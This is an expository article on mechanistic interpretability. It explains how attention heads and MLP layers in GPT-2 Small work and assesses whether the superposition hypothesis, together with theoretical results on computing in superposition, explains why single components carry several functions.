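# Superposition as an explanation for attention heads and MLP layers that perform several computations at once

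## Heads, MLP layers and singular directions

Today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, usually describe each component as doing a single job. For example, they might describe one head as copying names and another as detecting repeated words.

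Many attention heads and MLP layers seem to perform several computations at once. One proposed explanation builds on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, represented as a direction in the network's activation space. Whether this explanation holds depends on the weight matrices inside a single component.

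### The residual stream

The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. It starts as the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. Each component computes a vector from the stream and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one number per vocabulary token. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

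Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; it is simply the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier components added. Components also read from it and write to it linearly, so its individual coordinates have no special standing. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same behaviour. This is why interpretability work looks for directions in the stream and pays little attention to, say, coordinate number 412. (The model also rescales the stream before each read, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues absorb most of it into the neighbouring weights and treat what remains as a variable scaling factor.)

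Most experiments on this subject use GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. It has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions (*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, 2024).

### Inside an attention head

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each map the 768-dimensional stream down to 64 dimensions, and W_O maps 64 dimensions back up to 768. Below, xᵢ is the stream at the position that receives information (the destination), and xⱼ is the stream at a position that supplies it (a source). The head computes the following, leaving out bias terms.

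1. The head forms a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xⱼ. Their dot product, divided by √64 = 8, is the attention score of destination i for source j.
2. A softmax over all sources up to and including position i converts the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. With only two sources, scores of 2 and 0 would give weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
3. The head forms a value W_V xⱼ for each source, takes the sum of the values weighted by aᵢⱼ, multiplies it by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i.

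The four matrices only ever act in pairs, so the same computation fits into two expressions:

score of i for j = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / 8

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, sets where the head attends. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, sets what the head writes once it attends there. Both are 768 by 768, but *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) stresses that they are different kinds of object. The OV matrix maps a stream vector to a stream vector, while the QK matrix takes two stream vectors, one from the destination and one from the source, and returns a single number.

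In a small one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that a head which raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This follows from the split between the head's QK and OV matrices. The QK matrix lets both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", but the OV matrix's output depends only on "keep", so the head raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in either case.

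### Why the rank is at most 64

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. In the OV matrix, W_V maps the input vector to 64 numbers, and W_O uses those numbers as the coefficients of its 64 columns. Every output is a combination of those columns, so the rank cannot exceed 64. The QK matrix also passes through a 64-dimensional space, so its rank has the same limit. For any one OV matrix, changing the source vector along at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions therefore has no effect on the matrix's output.

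*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a numerical check showing that every head's weight matrices in GPT-2 Small have rank exactly 64, the maximum possible, so their products do too. It also reports an "effective rank", which gives less weight to weak directions. The effective rank is fairly close to 64 on average, though some heads fall noticeably below, particularly in W_O.

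*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives the OV matrices of GPT-2 Small a rank of 65, one more than the 64 dimensions of each head would allow, because it folds the bias terms into the matrices before analysing them. The output bias reaches the residual stream without passing through the 64-dimensional bottleneck, so it adds one direction. The QK matrices stay at rank 64.

### MLP layers

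An MLP layer applies one linear map, then a nonlinear function, then a second linear map:

output = W_out f(W_in x)

An MLP layer computes W_out f(W_in x), again without biases, where x is the residual stream vector. W_in maps the 768 dimensions of x to 3,072 neurons, four for every dimension. The function f, which in GPT-2 is the GELU, acts on each neuron separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushing negative ones to near zero. W_out then maps the results back to 768 dimensions.

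Once its attention weights are fixed, a head is a linear map, so its matrices can be multiplied together. Elhage and colleagues note that the GELU prevents this in an MLP layer, because it is applied between W_in and W_out. Analyzing the layer with linear algebra therefore requires decomposing the two matrices separately.

| Matrix | Size in GPT-2 Small | Highest possible rank | Takes in | Gives out |
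|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 768 × 768 | 64 | destination and source vectors | one attention score |
| OV | 768 × 768 | 64 | source vector | addition to the stream |
| W_in | 3,072 × 768 | 768 | stream vector | neuron inputs |
| W_out | 768 × 3,072 | 768 | neuron outputs | addition to the stream |

### The singular value decomposition

An OV matrix has 589,824 entries, and reading them one by one is hopeless. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix M as a sum of much simpler matrices:

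M = Σₖ sₖ uₖ vₖᵀ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here r is the rank of M. The input vectors v₁, …, vᵣ have length one and are orthogonal to one another, as are the output vectors u₁, …, uᵣ. The singular values sₖ are positive numbers in descending order. Each term is a rank-one matrix that maps a vector x to sₖ (vₖ · x) uₖ. It measures how much of vₖ is present in x, scales that amount by sₖ, and writes the result along uₖ. A "singular direction" is one such term, with its input vector vₖ, output vector uₖ and strength sₖ.

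A 2 by 2 example shows the procedure. Take

```
M = [ 3  0 ]
    [ 4  5 ]
```

and multiply its transpose by M itself, which gives

```
MᵀM = [ 25  20 ]
      [ 20  25 ]
```

This matrix stretches the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) without turning them, by factors of 45 and 5. Scaled to length one, these vectors are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and the singular values are the square roots of the factors, s₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71 and s₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. To find the output vectors, apply M. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1), so u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10, which are again at right angles. Multiplying out the two terms gives

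```
[ 3  0 ]   [ 1.5  1.5 ]   [  1.5  −1.5 ]
[ 4  5 ] = [ 4.5  4.5 ] + [ −0.5   0.5 ]
```

The input (1, 1) triggers only the term with s₁, and (1, −1) only the term with s₂. The coordinate input (1, 0) triggers both, and the output is (1.5, 4.5) + (1.5, −0.5) = (3, 4). Either rule would be hard to guess from the matrix entries 3, 0, 4 and 5.

For a head in GPT-2 Small, the sum has 64 terms instead of two. In the OV matrix, each term detects one direction at the source and writes another at the destination. In the QK matrix, both vectors detect directions. Each term adds sₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)/8 to the score, so it raises attention when the destination contains uₖ and the source contains vₖ. The terms are orthogonal because the decomposition method requires it. Any matrix, even a random one, can be decomposed this way, so finding orthogonal terms in a head is not evidence that they correspond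 to anything the model does.

### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove its contribution and measure how much the behaviour degrades. A crude way to do this is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average output, so they replaced the output with its mean over a set of reference prompts.

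Two measures of the damage from altering a model come up repeatedly. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, so it depends on only two tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the intact model's whole probability distribution, p, with the altered model's, q. It is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero exactly when p and q are identical.

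### The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues set out to explain a narrow behaviour called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". IOI has since become a standard test case, and papers such as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still build on it.

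A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find the heads that do this. They replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a prompt with unrelated names, and kept the heads for which this changed the logit difference. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

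| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | pass information about a token to the position after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
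| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over if the name movers fail |

The duplicate token heads and induction heads both detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where. The S-inhibition heads attend from the last word of the prompt to the second "John" and move this information into the queries of the name movers, which then attend mainly to "Mary". The evidence is most direct for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the OV matrices of these three heads, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

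The circuit alone reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, but this figure overstates how complete the circuit is. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The study mostly did not examine the MLP layers, though knocking out all of them after the first made the model fail the task.

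### Whether a head is the right unit

The table gives each head one role, but some of the results do not fit this well. Most of the name movers (ordinary, negative and backup) also affect next-token predictions on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no indirect objects. The S-inhibition heads transmit two separable signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues altered each signal while holding the other fixed. Reversing the position signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while randomising the name signal reduced it to 2.45. However, they changed all four heads together, so the experiment cannot show whether each head carries both signals or different heads carry different signals.

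Ablating a whole head also cannot show whether the head performs one function or several, because it removes all 64 terms of the head's OV matrix at once. Ahmad and colleagues object that the standard methods treat heads and MLP layers as "atomic units", which presupposes that the boundaries between functions match the boundaries between components. Head 9.6 may be a name mover and also perform other functions, in which case the right unit of explanation would be smaller than a head.

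## The superposition hypothesis: more features than dimensions

One reason a head might carry several functions is that a model has a limited number of heads. GPT-2 Small, for example, has only 144. The superposition hypothesis starts from a similar shortage of dimensions for storing features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form. It holds that networks represent features as directions, that they represent more features than they have dimensions, and that they can tolerate the resulting overlap because features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. The hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which are single neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

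If the features have directions w₁, w₂, … and take the values f₁, f₂, … on some input, the activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … . The feature values can be complicated functions of the text, but the activation vector has to be a linear function of those values.

Some of the better evidence for linearity comes from a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, which Neel Nanda describes in a comment published with the 2022 paper. Nonlinear probes (small classifiers that read a property off the activations) could recover the state of each square, but linear probes could not, which counted against linearity. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, suggested that the network might still use directions, but for a different set of features. Nanda then found such directions, which encode whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the earlier probes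 had looked for whether it was black or white. Olah's prediction could easily have failed, so its success deserves some weight. The case also shows that a representation can look nonlinear because researchers have picked the wrong features.

### How much the overlap costs

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with the dimension. The price of using them is interference. Reading feature i by taking the dot product of h with its unit vector gives

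wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

so every other active feature leaks into the reading in proportion to its overlap with wᵢ.

Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an inner product that averages zero and is typically about 1/√m in size. For m = 768, that is 0.036. Suppose 20 other features are active, each with value 1. Each adds an error of about 0.036 to the reading of a given feature. These errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number: √20 × 0.036 ≈ 0.16. An active feature then reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, each give or take 0.16. A cut-off at 0.5 is roughly three standard deviations from either value, so about one inactive feature in a thousand will exceed it. If the network stores 10,000 features, that is around ten false positives on every input.

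The noise is √(k/m), where k is the number of active features. It depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the network stores, which is why sparsity matters so much. If 20 of 10,000 features are active, the density is 0.2%. At a density of 10%, 1,000 features would be active and the noise would be 1.14, which is larger than a signal of 1.

A network cannot reduce average overlap much below that of random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any set of unit vectors. For 10,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, this means a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.035, barely below the random figure. A network can still vary the sign of each overlap and which features overlap with each other.

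An attention head has far fewer dimensions. In 64 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/8, and 20 active features would produce noise of 0.56. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) uses the same arithmetic for queries and keys. With random entries of plus or minus one, a matching pair scores 64 and a mismatched pair typically scores about 8.

### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted a network whose features they knew in advance, so they made the features up. Each input x is a list of n numbers. Each number is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

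h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W are the feature directions, so the entries of WᵀW are their inner products. A diagonal entry shows how strongly the network stores a feature, and the off-diagonal entries are the interference. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

One experiment used n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The model without a ReLU stored the five most important features on orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen, whatever the sparsity. The model with a ReLU did the same when features were dense, but as features became sparser, it began to store extra ones on overlapping directions, starting with the less important.

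The simplest such arrangement is an antipodal pair, two features on opposite ends of one line. With W = [1, −1], the single hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, they partly or wholly cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability p. The error is 2p² for the antipodal pair, and p for storing one feature and always guessing zero for the other. At p = 0.01, that is 0.0002 against 0.01. Above p = ½, the pair is worse. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

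Three features can share a plane at 120° to one another. Each pair then has an inner product of −½, so when only one feature is active, the other two get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero, and recovery is exact. But if all three are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can tell the resulting hidden state from that of an empty input. Dense features often produce such collisions, so the scheme fails for them.

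To separate the roles of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and making the second feature 0.1 to 10 times as important as the first. Depending on these two settings, the network dropped the second feature, stored both as an antipodal pair, or gave the second the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) derives a similar trade-off mathematically in a related model. In that model, the most important features each get a full dimension and the least important get nothing. A middle group shares dimensions, but only if feature values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, as sparse features tend to.

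With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into regular shapes in small subspaces orthogonal to one another. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies. It clustered at ½ for antipodal pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). They suspect that this geometry is at least partly a quirk of the toy model. The basic result is better supported, since researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated it, though the Redwood group found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

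Features in these experiments were mostly independent. When the researchers made some of them occur together, training tended to give those features orthogonal directions and to overlap features that rarely occur together. This complicates studying a component on one narrow task, because the features active on that task may look orthogonal even though the network as a whole is in superposition.

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. The 2022 paper separately examined whether a network can also compute on overlapping features.

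### Evidence from language models

Researchers usually look for superposed features in a real model by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the hypothesis holds, those directions should be the model's features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge report, in another comment on the 2022 paper, that on synthetic data their autoencoder learned almost exactly the directions they had built into the data, although their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Researchers have since used such dictionaries to detect and steer particular concepts in language models, with some success according to Shi and colleagues.

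The same survey lists the problems with autoencoders. An autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several dictionary entries. In a mathematical analysis, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that, in the regimes they studied, optimal autoencoders recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) constrained their autoencoders so that the directions barely moved from their random starting points, and these scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. That seems the most damaging result here, because it means that a good score does not show that the dictionary has found anything the model uses. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, so a dictionary with more directions than dimensions is not in itself evidence that the model has more features than dimensions.

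Scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows, provide a different kind of evidence. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a variant of the 2022 model in which some features were more frequent than others. They controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights and that they could also reverse. With little superposition, how loss fell with width m depended on the distribution of feature frequencies. With strong superposition, loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of distributions because, as shown above, a typical overlap of 1/√m gives a squared error of 1/m.

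They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as that feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, where the toy model predicts 1.

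Some of this result follows from counting, since more than 50,000 tokens cannot all have orthogonal rows in 768 dimensions. Random rows would also show the same 1/m pattern. The exponent for the loss is more interesting, but width and depth grow together in these families, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to the transformer layers falls at a similar rate. They also measured only the last matrix of each model, so the result supports superposition of tokens at the output but does not test the features that heads and MLP layers use in the middle of the network.

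### Objections to the hypothesis

Some features may occupy more than one dimension. The days of the week, for instance, might fit more naturally on a circle than on seven separate lines. Shi and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on concepts that span several dimensions, and by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on quantities that vary along curved surfaces. Such features are compatible with superposition, which requires only that enough features be one-dimensional, and subspaces of several dimensions can overlap just as lines can. They do make features harder to count, because a feature that occupies a plane could be mistaken for two or more separate ones.

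The number of features depends on how they are counted. Even in the antipodal example, a ReLU decoder finds two usable features in one dimension, while a linear decoder recovers neither accurately. In practice, different measures can move in opposite directions. According to Shi and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that training toy models to resist adversarial attacks lowered their estimate of features per dimension, while Bereska and colleagues (2025), who counted features with sparse autoencoders, found that such training can raise the count. The hypothesis requires only that there are more features than dimensions, not an exact number. But showing even this for a language model requires knowing what its features are, and work with the dictionaries has not settled that.

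The objection most relevant to shared components is that polysemantic neurons, which the superposition hypothesis was meant to explain, may have other causes. One possible cause that Bereska and Gavves (2024) list in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* is that features lie on orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two features each have their own neuron and the pair of features is rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions are still orthogonal and there are no more features than dimensions.

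Polysemanticity can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied this incidental polysemanticity in networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. At random initialisation, several features can by chance be closest to the same neuron, and a training penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise in the activations, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues proved the effect in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review, summarises their mathematical result as a constant fraction of features colliding in this way. A rough calculation shows why collisions are common. If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 50 pairs of features share a neuron, and with 1,000 neurons about five pairs still do.

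Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained language model. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition in the strict sense, which requires both overlapping directions and more features than dimensions. Rotation can make neurons polysemantic without either condition, and accident can make features overlap even when there are enough dimensions to keep them separate. The evidence from neurons hardly applies to attention heads. No activation function acts on a head's 64 dimensions one at a time, so no single coordinate means anything by itself, as in the residual stream.

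## From stored features to several functions in one component

The superposition hypothesis concerns how many features fit in a vector, and a head or MLP layer also has to compute something from them. Getting from stored features to components that hold several functions takes an argument with four premises:

1. The residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions, on overlapping directions.
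2. Only a few of those features are active on any one input.
3. A model has more useful functions to carry out than it has components.
4. Training packs several functions into one component whenever the gain exceeds the cost of the interference.
5. Therefore a single component will hold several functions, and a single function may extend over several components.

### How well the premises hold

The claim that useful functions outnumber components is the hardest to doubt. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, or 156 components in total. It needs two rules, each combining a first name with a surname, to store the facts that Michael Jordan played basketball and Michael Phelps swam, and it stores a great many facts of this kind.

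This premise also makes most of the others unnecessary. If a model carries out more functions than it has components, some component must hold at least two, whether or not anything is in superposition. The OV matrices of the 144 heads have 64 dimensions each, or 9,216 in all, so the heads could write thousands of different outputs, each on its own orthogonal direction within its head. Superposition in the strict sense also predicts that some heads hold more than 64 functions, and the other premises matter for that stronger prediction.

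The evidence in the previous section that the stream stores features in superposition is incomplete. If it does, every component's input already contains some interference, which makes it harder to pack several functions into one component.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) rely on sparse features in all the constructions in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, but they consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. The functions have to be sparse too. A head that attends to the previous token does so at every position, so any other function in that head would face constant interference.

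The premise about training is the weakest. A network can also lower its loss by computing the most valuable functions accurately and ignoring the rest, as the 2022 toy models did when features were dense. Whether training leads to this or to packing depends on the data and the loss function, so a proof that packing is possible doesn't show that it will happen. Such proofs are still useful, because the argument would fail if components could not compute on overlapping features.

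### Absolute values with too few neurons

In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute value of every input feature. The features were sparse as before but now ranged from −1 to 1:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network learned this solution when it had three features and six neurons. In a second test, it had 100 features and only 40 neurons, and each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features mostly stayed dedicated to them, while some of the other neurons became highly polysemantic.

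Part of the mechanism is visible in the weights. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to output A with weight ½ and to output B with weight 2. A positive A comes out correctly (2 × ½ = 1), and so does a negative B (½ × 2 = 1). But each feature also leaks into the other's output. B adds a quarter of its size to output A, while A adds four times its size to output B. A second neuron corrects the larger leak by pushing output B far below zero whenever A is active, and the final ReLU turns the negative number into zero.

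These networks were trained, so the experiment gives some support to the premise about training. It does not show how much the networks gained by packing, because changing the sparsity changes the task, so losses at different sparsities can't be compared.

### Universal AND

Hänni and colleagues chose a task that lends itself to proofs, which they call the universal AND. The input is m features, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them active. For every pair of features, some linear readout of the network's neurons must give their AND (1 if both are active, 0 otherwise) to within a small error ε. The task resembles factual recall, where "Michael" and "Jordan" together mean something that neither means alone.

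A layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is exactly the AND of x₁ and x₂. For 100 features, that takes 4,950 neurons. A construction with random weights needs fewer neurons. Each neuron connects to each input with some small probability p. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of its connected inputs are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the neurons that connect to both members.

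Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1. Each neuron then reads about 10 of the 100 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 10 neurons. If only inputs A, B and C are active, the readouts are as follows.

- For A and B, each of the 10 shared neurons gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, except that about one of them also connects to C and gives 2. The average is 1.1, where the right answer is 1.
- For A and an inactive input D, most of the shared neurons give 1 − 1 = 0. About one also connects to B and about one to C, and each of these gives 1. The average is 0.2 instead of 0.
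- For two inactive inputs, a shared neuron fires only if it happens to connect to at least two of A, B and C. The average is about 0.03.

So 1,000 neurons give a usable answer for most of the 4,950 pairs. Some pairs will by chance share few neurons, or share too many with a third input, and their errors will be larger. Keeping the error small for every pair requires more neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width proportional to (log m)⁸/ε² is enough, which for large m is far less than one neuron per pair.

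The theorem describes very wide networks and guarantees little at realistic sizes. With natural logarithms, ε = ½ and a constant factor of one, (log m)⁸/ε² exceeds the number of pairs until there are more than 30,000 inputs. The small example suggests that the construction does better than its guarantee.

It also assumes that each input feature arrives on its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer can first estimate each feature by a dot product with its direction, and a single matrix can combine this step with the random weights. Interference in those estimates raises the required width to roughly √m. In a deep network, the errors would also grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add an error-correcting layer after each round of ANDs. With these layers, a network of width about m^(2/3) can run circuits of m features through many layers. They note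 that small changes to an activation vector in GPT-2 Small often barely affect the output, which they regard as weak evidence of such correction.

They also prove that an untrained MLP layer makes the AND of every pair of features available, provided the layer is sufficiently wide and has normally distributed random weights and no bias. The AND of two features can be read by adding the activations of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, subtracting the activations of the others, and rescaling. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so the difference is positive. Otherwise, it averages out to zero.

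One can take this as encouraging, since training would only have to select the useful ANDs. It also weakens the common evidence from linear probes, because a probe may be able to read a function off a component's output even if nothing later in the network uses the result. Hänni and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and extend the caution to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

### How many functions an MLP layer can compute

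Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, looked for the limits of such constructions. In their version, the network has to compute a particular list of m′ ANDs with its inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition.

Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound by counting. With m inputs there are about m²/2 pairs, so there are about (m²/2)^m′ possible lists of m′ pairs. Each list requires a different setting of the parameters, so the number of bits the parameters hold must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists, which grows at least as fast as m′ log m′. A layer with n neurons and an n by n weight matrix has n² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). The argument holds for any activation function and any arrangement of the weights, and they extend it to networks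 that are allowed some mistakes.

They also give an explicit construction that needs about √m′ · log m′ neurons, close to the lower bound. It makes no errors when the number of active inputs is bounded, so layers can be stacked without accumulating noise. The bounds mean that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas n dimensions can store exponentially many. So the number of almost orthogonal directions in a layer is a poor guide to how many functions it can compute.

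The universal-AND theorem for clean inputs seems to beat this limit, since it needs far fewer than √m′ neurons. Adler and Shavit explain that only the neurons are in superposition in that case. The readouts, one for each pair, are outside the network and do not count towards its size.

An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has about 4.7 million weights. If each held four bits, and ignoring constant factors, the layer could specify nearly a million ANDs with its 3,072 neurons. That leaves plenty of room for superposition in the strict sense, but such a high upper limit is weak evidence of how many functions the layer actually holds.

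### Small networks inside a large one

In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks. They asked how many could run inside one larger network if any given input needs only a few of them. If each small network had its own neurons, M/m of them would fit, where M and m are the numbers of neurons per layer in the large network and in each small one. In their construction, the limit depends on the number of parameters instead. The large network needs roughly as many parameters as all the small ones combined, multiplied by the number of small networks active at once.

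The construction replaces each neuron of a small network with several copies in the large network, and averages the copies to read the result. Many small networks share each neuron in the large one. If few small networks are active, most of the copies have the right value and the average is nearly correct. Because all components add their outputs to the same residual stream, the copies can be in different components, so this redundancy also leads us to expect one function to extend over several components.

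Bushnaq and Mendel's error estimates for networks with several layers were wrong, because the noise grew too much from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs the construction. It places T small circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network D neurons wide, with at most z circuits active at a time. Two small circuits may share neurons in the large network, but any neuron of one and any neuron of the other have at most one in common. Relative to the signal, the errors are then roughly

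typical error ≈ √(z T d² / D²)

worst error ≈ √(z² T d² log T / D²)

Keeping even the worst error below the signal limits the number of circuits to about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

The limit comes from noise that passes through inactive circuits. Active circuits leak small signals into neurons they share with inactive ones. An inactive circuit's activations should be zero, but its weights remain, and in the next layer they can carry the leaked signal back into the active circuits as noise. For the construction to work, inactive circuits must not respond to small disturbances, which is harder to build than to assume. *Rotations in Superposition*, a hand-coded follow-up, gives each circuit an indicator that marks it as on, and spreads the indicator over several neurons for robustness. Spreading it further would break the rule on shared neurons.

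Dedicated neurons would fit D/d circuits, so superposition increases capacity by a factor of about D/(z²d), before the logarithmic factor. For example, a network might have layers 3,072 neurons wide (D), as in GPT-2 Small's MLPs, and circuits 16 neurons wide (d), with five active at once (z). Dedicated neurons would fit 192 circuits. With superposition, the formula for the worst error reaches the size of the signal at about 260 circuits, which is little improvement. If a typical error of a third of the signal is acceptable, about 800 circuits fit. These figures ignore constant factors, but they suggest that at this width the benefit depends heavily on having small circuits, few of them active, and a tolerance for occasional failures.

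### Capacity in attention heads

Adler studied the corresponding question for the part of an attention layer that decides where to attend. The layer must learn a list of m′ relations, each an ordered pair of items in which the first should attend to the second. Given any selection of items, it must find every listed relation among them. The resource is the total key dimension, the number of heads times the dimension of each head's keys. In GPT-2 Small, this is 12 × 64 = 768 per layer.

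Adler proves that the total key dimension has to grow roughly as m′/d_model, up to logarithmic factors, where d_model is the dimension of the residual stream. This is again because the parameters must be able to specify the list. The number of entries in a layer's query matrices is d_model times the total key dimension, and the same is true of its key matrices, so the number of relations can grow about as fast as the number of weights.

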